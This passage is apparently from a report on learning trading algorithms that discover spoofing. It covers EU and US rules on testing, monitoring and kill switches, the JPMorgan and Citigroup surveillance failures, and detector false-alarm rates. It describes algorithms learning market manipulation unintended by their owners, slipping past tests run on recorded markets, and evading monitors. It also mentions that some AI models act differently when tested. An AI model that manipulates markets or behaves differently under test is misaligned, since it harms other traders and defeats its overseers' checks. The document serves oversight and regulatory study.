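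The calculation could still help an investigator who has no human plan to examine, because it measures the algorithm's preference in place of a person's intention. But it shows what benefits the algorithm, which the owner may never have known.

### Running the check before release

To run the test, a firm or supervisor would need a record of every order, cancellation and trade in the relevant stock. The researchers used one month of data and left out the first and last 15 minutes of each day.

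1. Choose the interval at which the algorithm will act, and classify the book as buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy at each step.
2. Estimate the six fill probabilities. For this, the researchers added imaginary one-share orders to the back of the queue and recorded whether they would have filled before the next step.
3. Count how often the book moves from each imbalance to each other one, and measure the average spread.
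4. Estimate κ, the chance that a large order fails to tilt the book.
5. Check the inequalities.
6. Calculate the best strategy for the firm's own λ and γ, and look for large orders on one side followed by orders on the other.

The fourth step is the hardest. A firm can't place large orders just to see how others react, because that might itself be manipulation. It would have to study large orders that it or other traders placed for honest reasons. The 2023 paper reports how large κ may be but does not estimate its value.

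The fill probabilities have a related weakness. They come from order books that probably tilted mostly because people really wanted to buy or sell, and those people's later orders helped fill the imaginary orders. A fake order has no such demand behind it, so the estimates may overstate the benefit of spoofing.

The sixth step matters more than the fifth because the inequalities show only that some λ leads to spoofing. The basic inequalities held for every stock in the sample, so a test that relied on them would flag almost every stock. The model has only 33 states, from three kinds of imbalance and inventories from −5 to 5, so a computer can find the best strategy for a given λ very quickly.

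García Arenas suggests that regulators compare fill probabilities across order books to find where manipulation is most likely. Because the basic conditions hold so often, ranking markets by the size of the gaps in these probabilities would be more useful than listing which markets pass or fail.

### What to change if the algorithm would spoof

The firm could raise λ. The paper gives a value above which spoofing cannot be the best strategy for a market maker with any inventory. For one holding *q* shares, the value is

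$$\bar\lambda=\frac{(p^b_\omega-p^a_\omega)\,\vartheta/2+\vartheta/m}{p^a_\omega(2q-1)+p^b_\omega(2q+1)}$$

where ϑ is the average spread and *m* is the smallest of the probabilities of moving between imbalances. A similar formula applies to negative inventory, and the firm must exceed the highest value in any state. For Intel at one-second steps, this is about $3, or nearly 300 times the spread. The researchers themselves say that λ must be several orders of magnitude below the spread, or the market maker will not trade at all. The formula therefore can't certify any usable algorithm as safe. Spoofing may stop at a much lower λ, but the firm would have to find that value by recalculating the strategy.

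Restricting the permitted actions looks more promising. In the model, an algorithm without large orders can't spoof, and an honest market maker doesn't need them. A real firm could cap the total size of its orders on each side, because many small orders can tilt a book just as a large one can. With queues of average size, about 125 extra shares at the bid make Microsoft's book buy-heavy, while Cisco's takes about 2,000, so each stock would need its own cap. A less restrictive rule would allow large orders only on the side that brings inventory back towards zero. This would rule out the pattern in the Intel example, where a market maker that wants to sell places a large buy order.

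An exchange could reduce the tick size, the smallest permitted difference between prices. Spoofing stops being profitable as the spread approaches zero, because a market order then costs almost nothing. Intel's average spread was 1.005 ticks, so a smaller tick would probably narrow it. Tesla's was more than two ticks, so a smaller tick is less certain to narrow it. But if fill probabilities stay the same, halving the spread affects the best strategy exactly as doubling λ does, and the simulations suggest that a change of that size would achieve little.

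The model has no fees, but a firm can include a fee in the algorithm's reward. In the Intel example, with λ at 0.01 cents, the spoof beats patient selling by about 0.023 cents, so a charge slightly above that on the large order would make patient selling the better choice. The charge would have to grow with the size of the algorithm's genuine sell order. If an exchange imposed it on cancelled or expired orders, honest market makers would pay it too.

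### Where the model may not apply

Real trading programs use far more inputs than their inventory and one of three imbalances. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the Dutch regulator, which found programs using between 100 and 1,000. With the extra information, a program might find more profitable honest strategies or new ways to manipulate, and a firm can't tell which from the inequalities. Some of the model's other simplifications seem less important. The researchers found that spoofing can still be the best strategy when trading ends after 30 steps. García Arenas reports that manipulation can also arise when the share's value has a trend, when orders can rest at several prices, and when more than one share of a large order can fill.

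In the model, other traders do not learn. If real traders noticed that large bids often vanish, they would stop reacting to them and the fill probabilities would change. García Arenas acknowledges this and says that a firm can check the conditions again with new estimates. A supervisor could do the same, but a result based on last month's market may not hold once the algorithm has changed how others trade.

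A market-making algorithm can profit from another's spoofing without spoofing itself. The researchers let their two market makers continue learning together. When they traded Cisco stock in one-second steps and each began with four shares, the cautious one stopped spoofing entirely and the tolerant one completed 13 spoofs on average. The cautious one profited when the other's spoofs unbalanced the order book, but a search of its own orders would find no spoofs.

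The method assumes that the algorithm finds the best strategy, and the 2024 talk lists guaranteed convergence among the model's assumptions. Q-learning with a table is guaranteed to converge if it tries every action in every state often enough and the market stays the same, but this could take a very long time in practice. The 0.023-cent advantage in the Intel example is much smaller than a one-cent price move, so an algorithm learning from live trades would need a great many attempts to detect it. An algorithm that calculates its strategy from estimated probabilities would find it immediately.

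Deep networks generally have no such guarantee. They may miss the best strategy, or settle on a form of manipulation that the model does not contain. Warlick's deep Q-network often found profitable strategies without spoofing, so an opportunity to spoof does not determine what a network learns. A firm could train its own network in the 33-state model, where it can calculate the right answer, and see whether the network learns to spoof. If it does, the firm knows that its training method can produce manipulation. But a network that doesn't spoof in the model may still learn to do so in a real market, where it has hundreds of other inputs.

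## European rules on testing, monitoring and yearly validation

A firm that uses the conditions of Cartea and colleagues to check whether spoofing would pay does so voluntarily. EU law makes other checks compulsory. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6 (for "regulatory technical standards"), sets out how investment firms must test trading algorithms, limit their orders and monitor them. It has applied since January 2018 and contains only a few fixed numbers:

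| Duty | Article | Deadline or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about unexpected trading by an algorithm | 16 | Within 5 seconds of the event |
| Alert about possible manipulation | 13 | Start of the next trading day, or its end if people do part of the work |
| Review of the surveillance system | 13 | At least once a year |
| Self-assessment and validation report | 9 | Once a year |
| Stress tests | 10 | Twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months |
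| Order records of high-frequency traders | 28 | Kept for five years |

Firms set most other limits themselves, including the largest order an algorithm may send.

Suppose a Dutch firm makes markets in shares with a program that learns from profit. Every night, the firm retrains the program on its trading logs, which include other traders' responses to its orders. The firm therefore runs a slightly different version each trading day, or about 250 versions a year.

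The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) acknowledges in a supervisory briefing that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the directive behind it, specifically addresses AI. The briefing explains how national regulators should apply the rules to AI anyway, but it is not binding.

### Testing before release

Article 5 requires a firm to have methods for developing and testing an algorithm before releasing or substantially updating it. A person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The methods must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, complies with RTS 6 and the trading venue's rules, and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off if necessary.

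Manipulation is not on this list. A spoof that moves a share price by a few cents is not obviously disorderly. It may also count as intended if the firm's only stated aim is profit, because spoofing can achieve that aim. Market abuse law still bans manipulation, and the venue's rules usually do too. ESMA also reads the testing duty broadly, saying that firms must test their algorithms to avoid facilitating abusive practices.

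The Dutch firm could make the test for unintended behaviour more useful by writing down what it intends its program to do, such as placing large orders only on the side where the firm wants to trade. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms that trade with their own money, found that many kept an inventory describing each algorithm's intended behaviour.

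Article 6 adds conformance testing, which checks that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's matching system and reads the exchange's data correctly. An algorithm designed for spoofing can pass this test as easily as a legitimate one.

Under Article 7, firms must test for unintended behaviour, disorderly trading and compliance with RTS 6 in an environment separate from their live systems. They may use their own environment or one from an exchange or vendor, but they remain responsible for the testing. The Dutch firm can test each new version between the close of trading and the next morning. A program that kept learning during the day would be harder to test this way, because it would change in the live market before anyone could check the change.

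### Test markets that do not react

Article 7 does not require the traders in a test environment to react to the algorithm's orders. The FCA found that some firms tested algorithms on invented scenarios, some on recorded periods of market stress, and others on both. Spoofing earns nothing in a test on recorded data because the recorded traders cannot react to it, but a program that has already learned to spoof in live trading may still do so in the test.

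In the order book used earlier, for instance, the program buys 200 shares at 100.04 and bids for 3,000 at 100.01. In the recording, the best bid stays at 100.02, and the program cancels its bid and sells at a loss of four dollars. A tester who checks only profits and price movements sees a small losing trade, and would have to check the orders to find that the program also cancelled an unfilled bid 15 times as large as its holding.

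Even a careful tester may see the bid but not the sale that completes the pattern. If the program has learned to sell only after the price rises, it will not sell when tested on a recording in which the price stays flat. A recording also can't show whether the bid would have misled anyone, which matters under the EU's definition of manipulation.

A simulator with traders who react can show this if some of them read the order book. Without traders who do, spoofing will fail in the simulator but may still work in the market. Finding manipulation in a simulator is therefore more informative than finding none. It is particularly hard to rule out manipulation by the Dutch program this way because its training logs contain real reactions, possibly including some that the simulator's designers never thought of.

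The FCA found that some firms focused their tests on whether the algorithm worked, and gave conduct risks (the risks of breaking rules on market behaviour) more attention in surveillance after trading. The FCA wants firms to consider these risks throughout development and testing.

### Limits on the first day and on every order

Article 8 requires firms, before they release an algorithm, to limit how many instruments and venues it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, and its positions. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, call for cautious limits and closer monitoring. The firms that the FCA reviewed released algorithms slowly and in phases, and some began with small pilot trades.

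Starting a program under strict limits reduces the damage from a malfunction, but it can hide a strategy that works only with large orders. If the Dutch program may bid for no more than 100 shares, it can't noticeably shift the balance of an order book with thousands of shares waiting. Spoofing becomes possible only when the firm raises the limit, so the firm should test the program again then, even if its code has not changed.

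Article 15 requires automatic controls on each order before it reaches the exchange:

- price collars, which block orders outside a set price range
- maximum order values and volumes
- limits on the number of messages
- a throttle that disables the algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it.

ESMA says firms must use hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader as an order nears a limit. It also wants firms to take account of the risks of reinforcement learning and other advanced AI when they design these controls.

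These controls mainly protect against mistakes. The five-step spoof takes only six messages, far too few to exceed a limit meant for a fast trader. A maximum order size of 1,000 shares would block the 3,000-share bid, but the program could learn to place three bids of 1,000. ESMA expects firms that split a large order into smaller ones to apply the limits to the total as well, but a learning program may decide on each of the three bids separately, with no large order to split. The firm would need its own cap on the combined size of the program's waiting orders on one side of the book. Article 15 does not list such a cap, although the firm's general risk limits might have a similar effect.

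### Five seconds for disorder, a day for manipulation

Article 16 requires the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor its trading in real time. The risk management function or another independent control function must also do so, and its staff must be able to challenge the trader. According to ESMA, neither the head of the trading desk nor the IT department is independent enough for this second role.

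The monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, even if it seems quick to a person. Suppose each spoof takes three seconds, the alert arrives five seconds after the first one ends, and a trader needs another 30 seconds to stop the program. The program could complete 12 spoofs before the trader stops it.

This alert is designed to catch disorderly or unexpected trading. Article 13 separately requires an automated surveillance system to detect manipulation across all of the firm's orders. Its alerts may come as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if part of the process is manual. Staff must refer suspicious activity to the compliance function, which may have to report it to the regulator.

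If the Dutch program spoofs profitably on Monday, that night's training counts the profits in favor of the strategy. The alert arrives on Tuesday, when the new version is already trading. The firm can avoid this by running its surveillance before the training and keeping every flagged trade out of the training data until someone has reviewed it. Alternatively, it could use Byrd's formula to reduce the profit counted in training for those trades.

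Reviewing every alert overnight would probably be unrealistic. If a surveillance system examines 10,000 sequences a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, staff need almost 17 hours to clear the 100 false alarms at ten minutes each. The FCA found that at some firms, a few employees were responsible for reviewing a large volume of alerts.

Investigators also need to know which version of an algorithm traded. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm behind every order, but a label that stays the same from night to night would not identify the version. The Dutch firm should therefore keep a copy of each version.

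Article 13 also offers some help with benchmark manipulation. When surveillance flags suspicious trades, the firm must compare them with its other relevant trading, which could reveal a contract that gains from the higher benchmark. But this comparison starts only after an alert, and loss-making purchases that just look like poor trading may never trigger one.

### The firm's kill switch

Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every venue where it trades. RTS 6 calls this "kill functionality". Compliance staff must have direct access to it or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

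Cancelling orders does not undo trades. If the firm stops the program just after it has placed its fake bids, the bids disappear but the firm still owns 200 shares, which someone has to sell. If the firm acts after the last step, no orders are left to cancel. Article 14 therefore requires a plan for managing positions after a shutdown, and a way to shut the algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. This matters especially for a market maker, since other traders may depend on its offers to buy and sell. The firm may do less harm by stopping one algorithm in one share than by withdrawing completely.

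RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy on using the kill switch but does not specify what should trigger it. According to ESMA, a firm that rents an algorithm from a vendor must be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent.

Stopping the Dutch program for a day would not remove what it had learned. Unless the firm also restored an earlier version or corrected the training data, the program might start spoofing again when it restarted.

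### The yearly validation

Article 9 requires the firm to review its algorithms, strategies, governance and emergency arrangements once a year. The risk management function writes a validation report with help from technical staff. If the firm has an internal audit function, it checks the report. Senior management approves the report, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. ESMA wants the assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article, and wants regulators to check how the assessment deals with AI.

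A yearly review of a single version of the Dutch program would cover only one of about 250. Validating the firm's whole process for producing, testing and approving new versions would be more useful. Reviewers could select past versions, including those that traded on volatile days, and run them all through the same test market.

As part of the review, the firm must also run stress tests at twice its highest message count and twice its highest trading volume from the previous six months. For example, if it measures its peaks by the day and handled at most four million messages in a day, it must test eight million. These tests show whether the systems can cope with heavy traffic. They need not include a sudden price fall that could lead Hall's imaginary Flo to amplify a shock, although Article 10 also refers to "market stresses" in general.

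### When is retraining a material change?

A firm must test an algorithm again after a material change or substantial update. ESMA defines such a change as any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the algorithm. It lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes after which firms should consider retesting.

On a literal reading, almost every nightly update is material, because retraining is meant to alter behaviour, so a designated person would have to authorise a new version almost every night. The firm could object that it has already approved the retraining process and that the nightly updates are part of the algorithm working as designed. This argument is weakest when many small recalibrations accumulate, which ESMA warns can produce a material change that nobody has tested.

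Suppose that when the program is trying to sell, its buy orders average 100 shares, and each nightly update raises that average by 1%. The firm retests only if the average changes by more than 5% overnight, so it never retests. After 70 nights the average order is about 200 shares, and after 250 it is about 1,200. If the firm instead compares each version with the last one it fully tested, the change exceeds 5% on the fifth night.

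A workable compromise would be to run automated tests every night on a fixed set of market situations, using limits that a person has set in advance. If the new version stayed within the limits, the designated person could authorise it after a short review. If it exceeded them, the firm would run the previous version until someone had investigated. Article 11 supports part of this approach because it requires a review before any material change to live trading systems but lets the depth of the review depend on the size of the change.

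The firm must also record when each material change happened, who made it, who approved it and what it was. With overnight retraining, no one chooses the new settings, so the firm should name the person responsible for the process. A reader would learn little about the change from a list of thousands of changed numbers, and more from a comparison of the orders that the old and new versions place in the same situations.

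### What supervisors have found

The FCA reported that firms' self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and most had a clear definition of a material change. But some firms had left parts of RTS 6 out of their assessments, including the sections on IT outsourcing and compliance training. At some firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge traders effectively. Firms that used outside algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, even though the firms remain fully responsible under RTS 6.

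Some firms had also invested too little in surveillance, the control most likely to catch a spoof. The FCA used attestations, or formal assurances, with two of the ten firms to make sure they improved (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). It did not publish how many firms had each weakness or assess learning algorithms separately, so its findings can't show how well firms would detect manipulation that an algorithm had learned by itself.

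ESMA's briefing drew on a 2024 joint review of pre-trade controls, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had such controls, but practices differed and were not always robust. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, announced in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) that it would request validation reports from some firms in the third quarter of 2026. It expects algorithms to be explainable and auditable, and firms to define a material change consistently.

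The AFM's factsheet *AI in Capital Markets* warns that self-learning models can manipulate markets even if nobody intends it, for example when their targets are too narrow. It calls for continued human oversight and holds firms responsible no matter how opaque their models become.

The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the proposals in two recent FCA consultations would not change its duties to test, monitor and validate algorithms. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes a plan to move parts of RTS 7, the related rules for trading venues, into the FCA's Handbook and to abolish RTS 8, which covers market-making agreements. That consultation closed in October 2026. The other, which closed in November, would remove short-selling flags from RTS 6's record-keeping requirements, according to the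 National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*.

### Does the AI Act require human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some financial ones, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but ESMA confirms that it does not currently include AI-based algorithmic trading. The list is subject to annual review. A trading system that interacts directly with people may have to meet transparency requirements.

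The AI Act's duty of human oversight therefore does not apply to the Dutch program. RTS 6 instead requires oversight by the person who authorises the program's release, the two sets of monitors and the compliance staff, none of whom has to approve individual orders.

FESE (2025), the trade body for European exchanges, favours a "human in the loop" for trading strategies so that people keep the final decision. When a program sends thousands of messages a minute, people can realistically decide only on its strategy, limits and new versions. Some firms have a trader approve orders before they go to the exchange. ESMA still counts this as algorithmic trading if a computer set the price, timing or size.

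### The American approach

US rules leave more of the method to firms. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders beyond set credit or capital limits, and to ensure compliance with other rules. Each broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Unlike RTS 6, the rule does not require a separate test environment or set a five-second limit for alerts.

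The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, partly fills the gap with Regulatory Notice 15-09 (2015), which recommends practices for assessing risk, developing and testing software, and monitoring algorithms after release. FINRA also makes individual developers accountable in a way that RTS 6 does not, by requiring people who design or significantly modify algorithmic strategies for trading shares to register as securities traders and pass an exam.

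In futures markets, the CFTC considered rules closer to the European ones. Its 2015 proposal, Regulation AT, included standards for testing algorithms and would have given officials access to firms' source code, which many firms opposed. The CFTC withdrew it in 2020 and adopted three broad principles for exchanges instead. These require exchanges to have rules for preventing, detecting and limiting disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and to report significant disruptions to the CFTC.

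### Principles or detailed rules?

The industry's main argument for principles over detailed rules is that the rules soon become outdated. Yearly validation is less suited to a program that changes every night than to software that people occasionally rewrite. Detailed rules can also encourage firms to produce paperwork instead of examining their risks, and the cost falls most heavily on small firms. Some requirements also overlap with a newer EU law on digital resilience, so the AFM has told firms to leave Articles 14 and 18 out of their self-assessments.

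The case for prescriptive rules is strongest where a precaution, such as Byrd's detector, costs a firm money and mainly protects other people, because a common requirement keeps competitors from gaining by leaving it out. Specific duties are also easier to enforce. The FCA could identify firms that had skipped parts of RTS 6 because it had a list of articles to check. The meaning of a duty to have "reasonable" controls may become clear only after something has gone wrong and a regulator or court has ruled.

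But the numbers in RTS 6 mainly concern speed, capacity and record-keeping, which are easier to measure than manipulation. A regulator could add a safeguard for learning programs without prescribing how firms build them. For example, it could prohibit firms from rewarding a program for profits from trades that surveillance has flagged but nobody has reviewed. Supervisors could check this by comparing the surveillance alerts with the training data, whichever learning method the firm used.

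## How live monitoring failed at two banks, and the proposal for a market-wide stop

European rules require a firm to raise an alert about disorderly trading within five seconds and an alert about possible manipulation within about a day. These deadlines achieve little if orders never reach the monitoring software or if nobody acts on the alerts. At JPMorgan, the software missed billions of orders over seven years. At Citigroup, hundreds of alerts appeared one morning in May 2022, and the staff on duty did not stop the trade. Both cases show how monitoring can fail even at large, well-funded banks, though neither involved an algorithm that had learned to manipulate.

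### The orders JPMorgan never checked

In about 2014, JPMorgan began using another company's software to check its futures trading for misconduct. The bank had not set up some of the data feeds properly, so the software did not receive every order. Nobody noticed until June 2021, when staff were connecting a new exchange. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), a global review then found gaps at 30 or more trading venues, some dating back to at least 2014.

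The worst gap was at a US futures exchange that the CFTC did not name. From 2014 to 2021, JPMorgan failed to check billions of order messages there, more than 99% of the total. The bank said most of them came from three large algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, which lets a client send orders to an exchange under a broker's membership.

If spoofing was spread evenly across those messages, a detector that recognised 99% of the spoofs it received would have caught fewer than 1% of the total, because it received fewer than 1% of the messages. Compliance staff would have seen very few alerts, as they would if everyone traded honestly. Exchanges run their own surveillance, so they may have monitored some of these orders, but an exchange can't see what a client does elsewhere.

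JPMorgan checked every quarter that its surveillance systems had received complete data, but it left out feeds that came directly from exchanges. It mistakenly assumed that data from such a "golden source" needed no testing. Even if an exchange's records are perfect, they can get lost on the way to the bank's software. Suppose an exchange counts 40 million messages from the bank's clients in a day and the surveillance system has received 300,000. Comparing the two numbers would reveal the gap immediately, without anyone having to decide what counts as manipulation.

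The gap was still there in September 2020, when JPMorgan settled the $920 million case mentioned earlier, over spoofing in precious metals and US Treasury futures. At the time, the bank told the CFTC that its systems covered more than 40 futures and options exchanges and used three main types of alert to detect spoofing and layering. JPMorgan says it did not yet know about the missing data. Johnson (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* that the promised enhancements had failed. A validator who reviewed only the design of the alerts would not have found the gap either.

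US bank supervisors fined JPMorgan in March 2024. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024) imposed a $250 million penalty, and the Federal Reserve (2024) imposed one of $98.2 million. The CFTC followed in May with $200 million but credited $100 million of the other payments, for a total of about $448 million. JPMorgan admitted the CFTC's findings on the extent and causes of the gaps. The CFTC did not find that the three trading firms had manipulated anything. In a February 2024 filing quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan said its own review, then nearly complete, had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market.

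JPMorgan told the CFTC that it had closed the gaps by 2023. The OCC's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2026), signed on 30 March, ended that agency's 2024 order against the bank, saying only that the bank's safety and soundness no longer required it. Orrick's *OCC releases March enforcement actions* (2026) explains that the OCC ends such orders when a bank has fully complied, when the requirements are outdated, or when it has moved unfinished requirements into a new order. The termination is therefore a good sign but doesn't prove that the surveillance now works. In April 2026, Banking Dive found no indication that the Federal Reserve had ended its companion order. The CFTC had separately required an independent consultant's review and quarterly progress reports, which continue until its enforcement division accepts a signed certificate of completion.

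### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. A unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) states that this was a mistake and not manipulation. The case is useful because the regulators reconstructed, almost minute by minute, what people did with the alerts.

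The trader did check the total. One field on the screen should have multiplied the units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead. The field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen had the correct value.

At 08:56, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. One soft warning should have given the basket's total value, but without the price feed it showed only a message that the total could not be found. The trader could have cancelled everything, but overrode all the soft warnings with one click. The trader then clicked OK on a last window that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

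The orders went to an algorithm that would sell the shares in small pieces over the rest of the day. The FCA's figures show where the bank's systems stopped them:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before reaching the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
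| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket, although the rounded values don't quite add up. The algorithm's slow schedule also limited the damage. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute.

Another hard limit, on the total value of a basket, would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because markets were so volatile at the start of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the incident, in which the control suspended only eight orders.

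The monitoring staff performed worse than the software. The desk that normally watched the bank's own orders had staff on leave, and at 08:48 it handed over to a team that usually watched clients' orders. In the six seconds from 08:56:40, the monitoring screen received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, which the covering team did not escalate. When European share prices fell, the team phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why, but did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup. Another team, which monitored for disorderly markets, used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering team at 09:31, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

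By then, the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07, a risk screen showed a large and rapidly growing short position when the trader expected the opposite. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. If the covering team had cancelled it within two minutes, and the algorithm had been selling at an even pace, sales would have been about $200 million instead of $1.4 billion.

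Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. Within two weeks, the bank had added a $4 billion limit on baskets, lowered the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

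The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls, and an earlier incident had revealed a similar problem with alerts. In May 2018, staff had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff split the purchase and bought two million shares, but did not notice the alert about the rejected sale until after the closing auction. Their monitoring tool did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The regulator also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them.

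### Why manipulation is harder to catch than a mistake

The mistaken basket was more than 7,000 times the intended size, so a single limit on order size could have stopped it. A spoof, however, can consist entirely of orders within the firm's limits. It may move the price of one share by only a few cents, which nobody will look for on the newswires.

A trader who has made a mistake also wants someone to stop it. If a colleague had phoned at 08:57 to ask whether the bank meant to sell $196 billion of shares, the answer would have settled the matter in seconds. An alert about possible spoofing is harder to resolve because the reviewer has to establish why an algorithm placed large bids and then withdrew them. The engineers may not know, and a manager whose bonus depends on the algorithm has a reason to accept an innocent explanation.

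Profits can also hide the problem. The CFTC's *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2020) dates the bank's misconduct from at least 2008 to 2016. The Citigroup trader found a far larger problem in 14 minutes by noticing that the bank had an unexpected position. A program that spoofs successfully may finish the day with no shares and a good profit, so a manager looking at the same screen would be reassured.

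In a separate case, the FCA fined the same Citigroup company about £12.6 million for gaps in its systems for detecting market abuse.

### When most alerts are false

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alerts if spoofing is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm checks one million sequences of orders a day and 100 of them are spoofs. The detector catches 90% of the spoofs and wrongly flags 1% of the honest sequences. It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alert, about 105 people would need a full eight-hour day to review them.

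The general formula is

$$P(\text{spoof}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of all sequences that are spoofs. The detector catches a share *s* of the spoofs and wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest sequences. When *p* is very small, improving *s* barely helps. In the example, raising *s* to 100% would add only ten correct alerts. To make half the alerts correct, the firm would have to reduce *f* from 1% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 honest sequences.

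Byrd's spoofing detector did slightly better than that in his simulation, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.007%. But about 3.2% of his sequences were spoofs, which is probably far more than in a real market. The next table keeps his detector's accuracy and changes only the base rate:

| Spoofs per million sequences | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
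| 32,000 (as in the simulation) | about 32,000 | 69 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 71 | 58% |
| 10 | 10 | 71 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 71 | 1.4% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to a real market, since undetected spoofs don't appear in the statistics. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher with real market makers present.

A firm can reduce the number of alerts by raising the detector's alert threshold, but then it will miss more spoofs. Filtering alerts has the same drawback. Citigroup's risk team had a manageable number of alerts on 2 May because its software had removed nearly all the important ones.

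Counting alerts by algorithm is more promising. Suppose the million sequences in the first example come from 200 algorithms with 5,000 each. An algorithm that doesn't spoof will trigger about 50 false alerts a day, and if the errors are independent, its count will rarely exceed 75 by chance. If one algorithm is responsible for all 100 spoofs, it will trigger about 139 alerts. A reviewer could start with that algorithm instead of working through 10,089 separate alerts. This method suits learning programs, because a program that has found a profitable spoof is likely to repeat it.

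The count will make some honest strategies look suspicious every day, so the firm should also compare each algorithm with its own past behavior. That comparison would miss a program that starts spoofing gradually. The count also identifies a spoofing program only after the program has misled people many times.

A firm can't simply connect its detector to a kill switch, because in the example each of the 200 algorithms would shut down about 50 times a day. An automatic stop makes more sense for limits that honest trading rarely reaches, such as the basket limit that was missing in London.

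### Breeden's case for looking beyond the firm

In her Sintra speech of June 2026, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and Citigroup's 284 missed alerts support her view. She added that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

Breeden's main concern about trading was again herding, in which many agents react alike and deepen a fall in prices. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, points out that people herd more slowly and unevenly because they hesitate and disagree. Monitoring within each firm may not help, since every agent could be working as intended and within its limits. She therefore wants regulators to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents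 do.

Breeden raised the possibility of safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading after a large price movement. She offered the idea as a subject for research and did not say who would operate the safeguards, what would trigger them or which programs they would cover.

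Some of that research is taking place in Project Logos, a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Researchers watch agents built on large language models trade in a simulated market to find out which design features lead to herding. They could, for instance, give every agent the same model in one run and different models in the next, which no regulator could do in a live market. Breeden said this kind of work could also explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals as well as profit.

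Breeden reported no results. The findings will depend on whether agents behave in a simulation as they would with real money, and she mentioned evidence that some models act differently when tested.

Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift because the Bank had long insisted that existing rules were enough. Breeden was more cautious, saying that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed" without proposing a specific rule.

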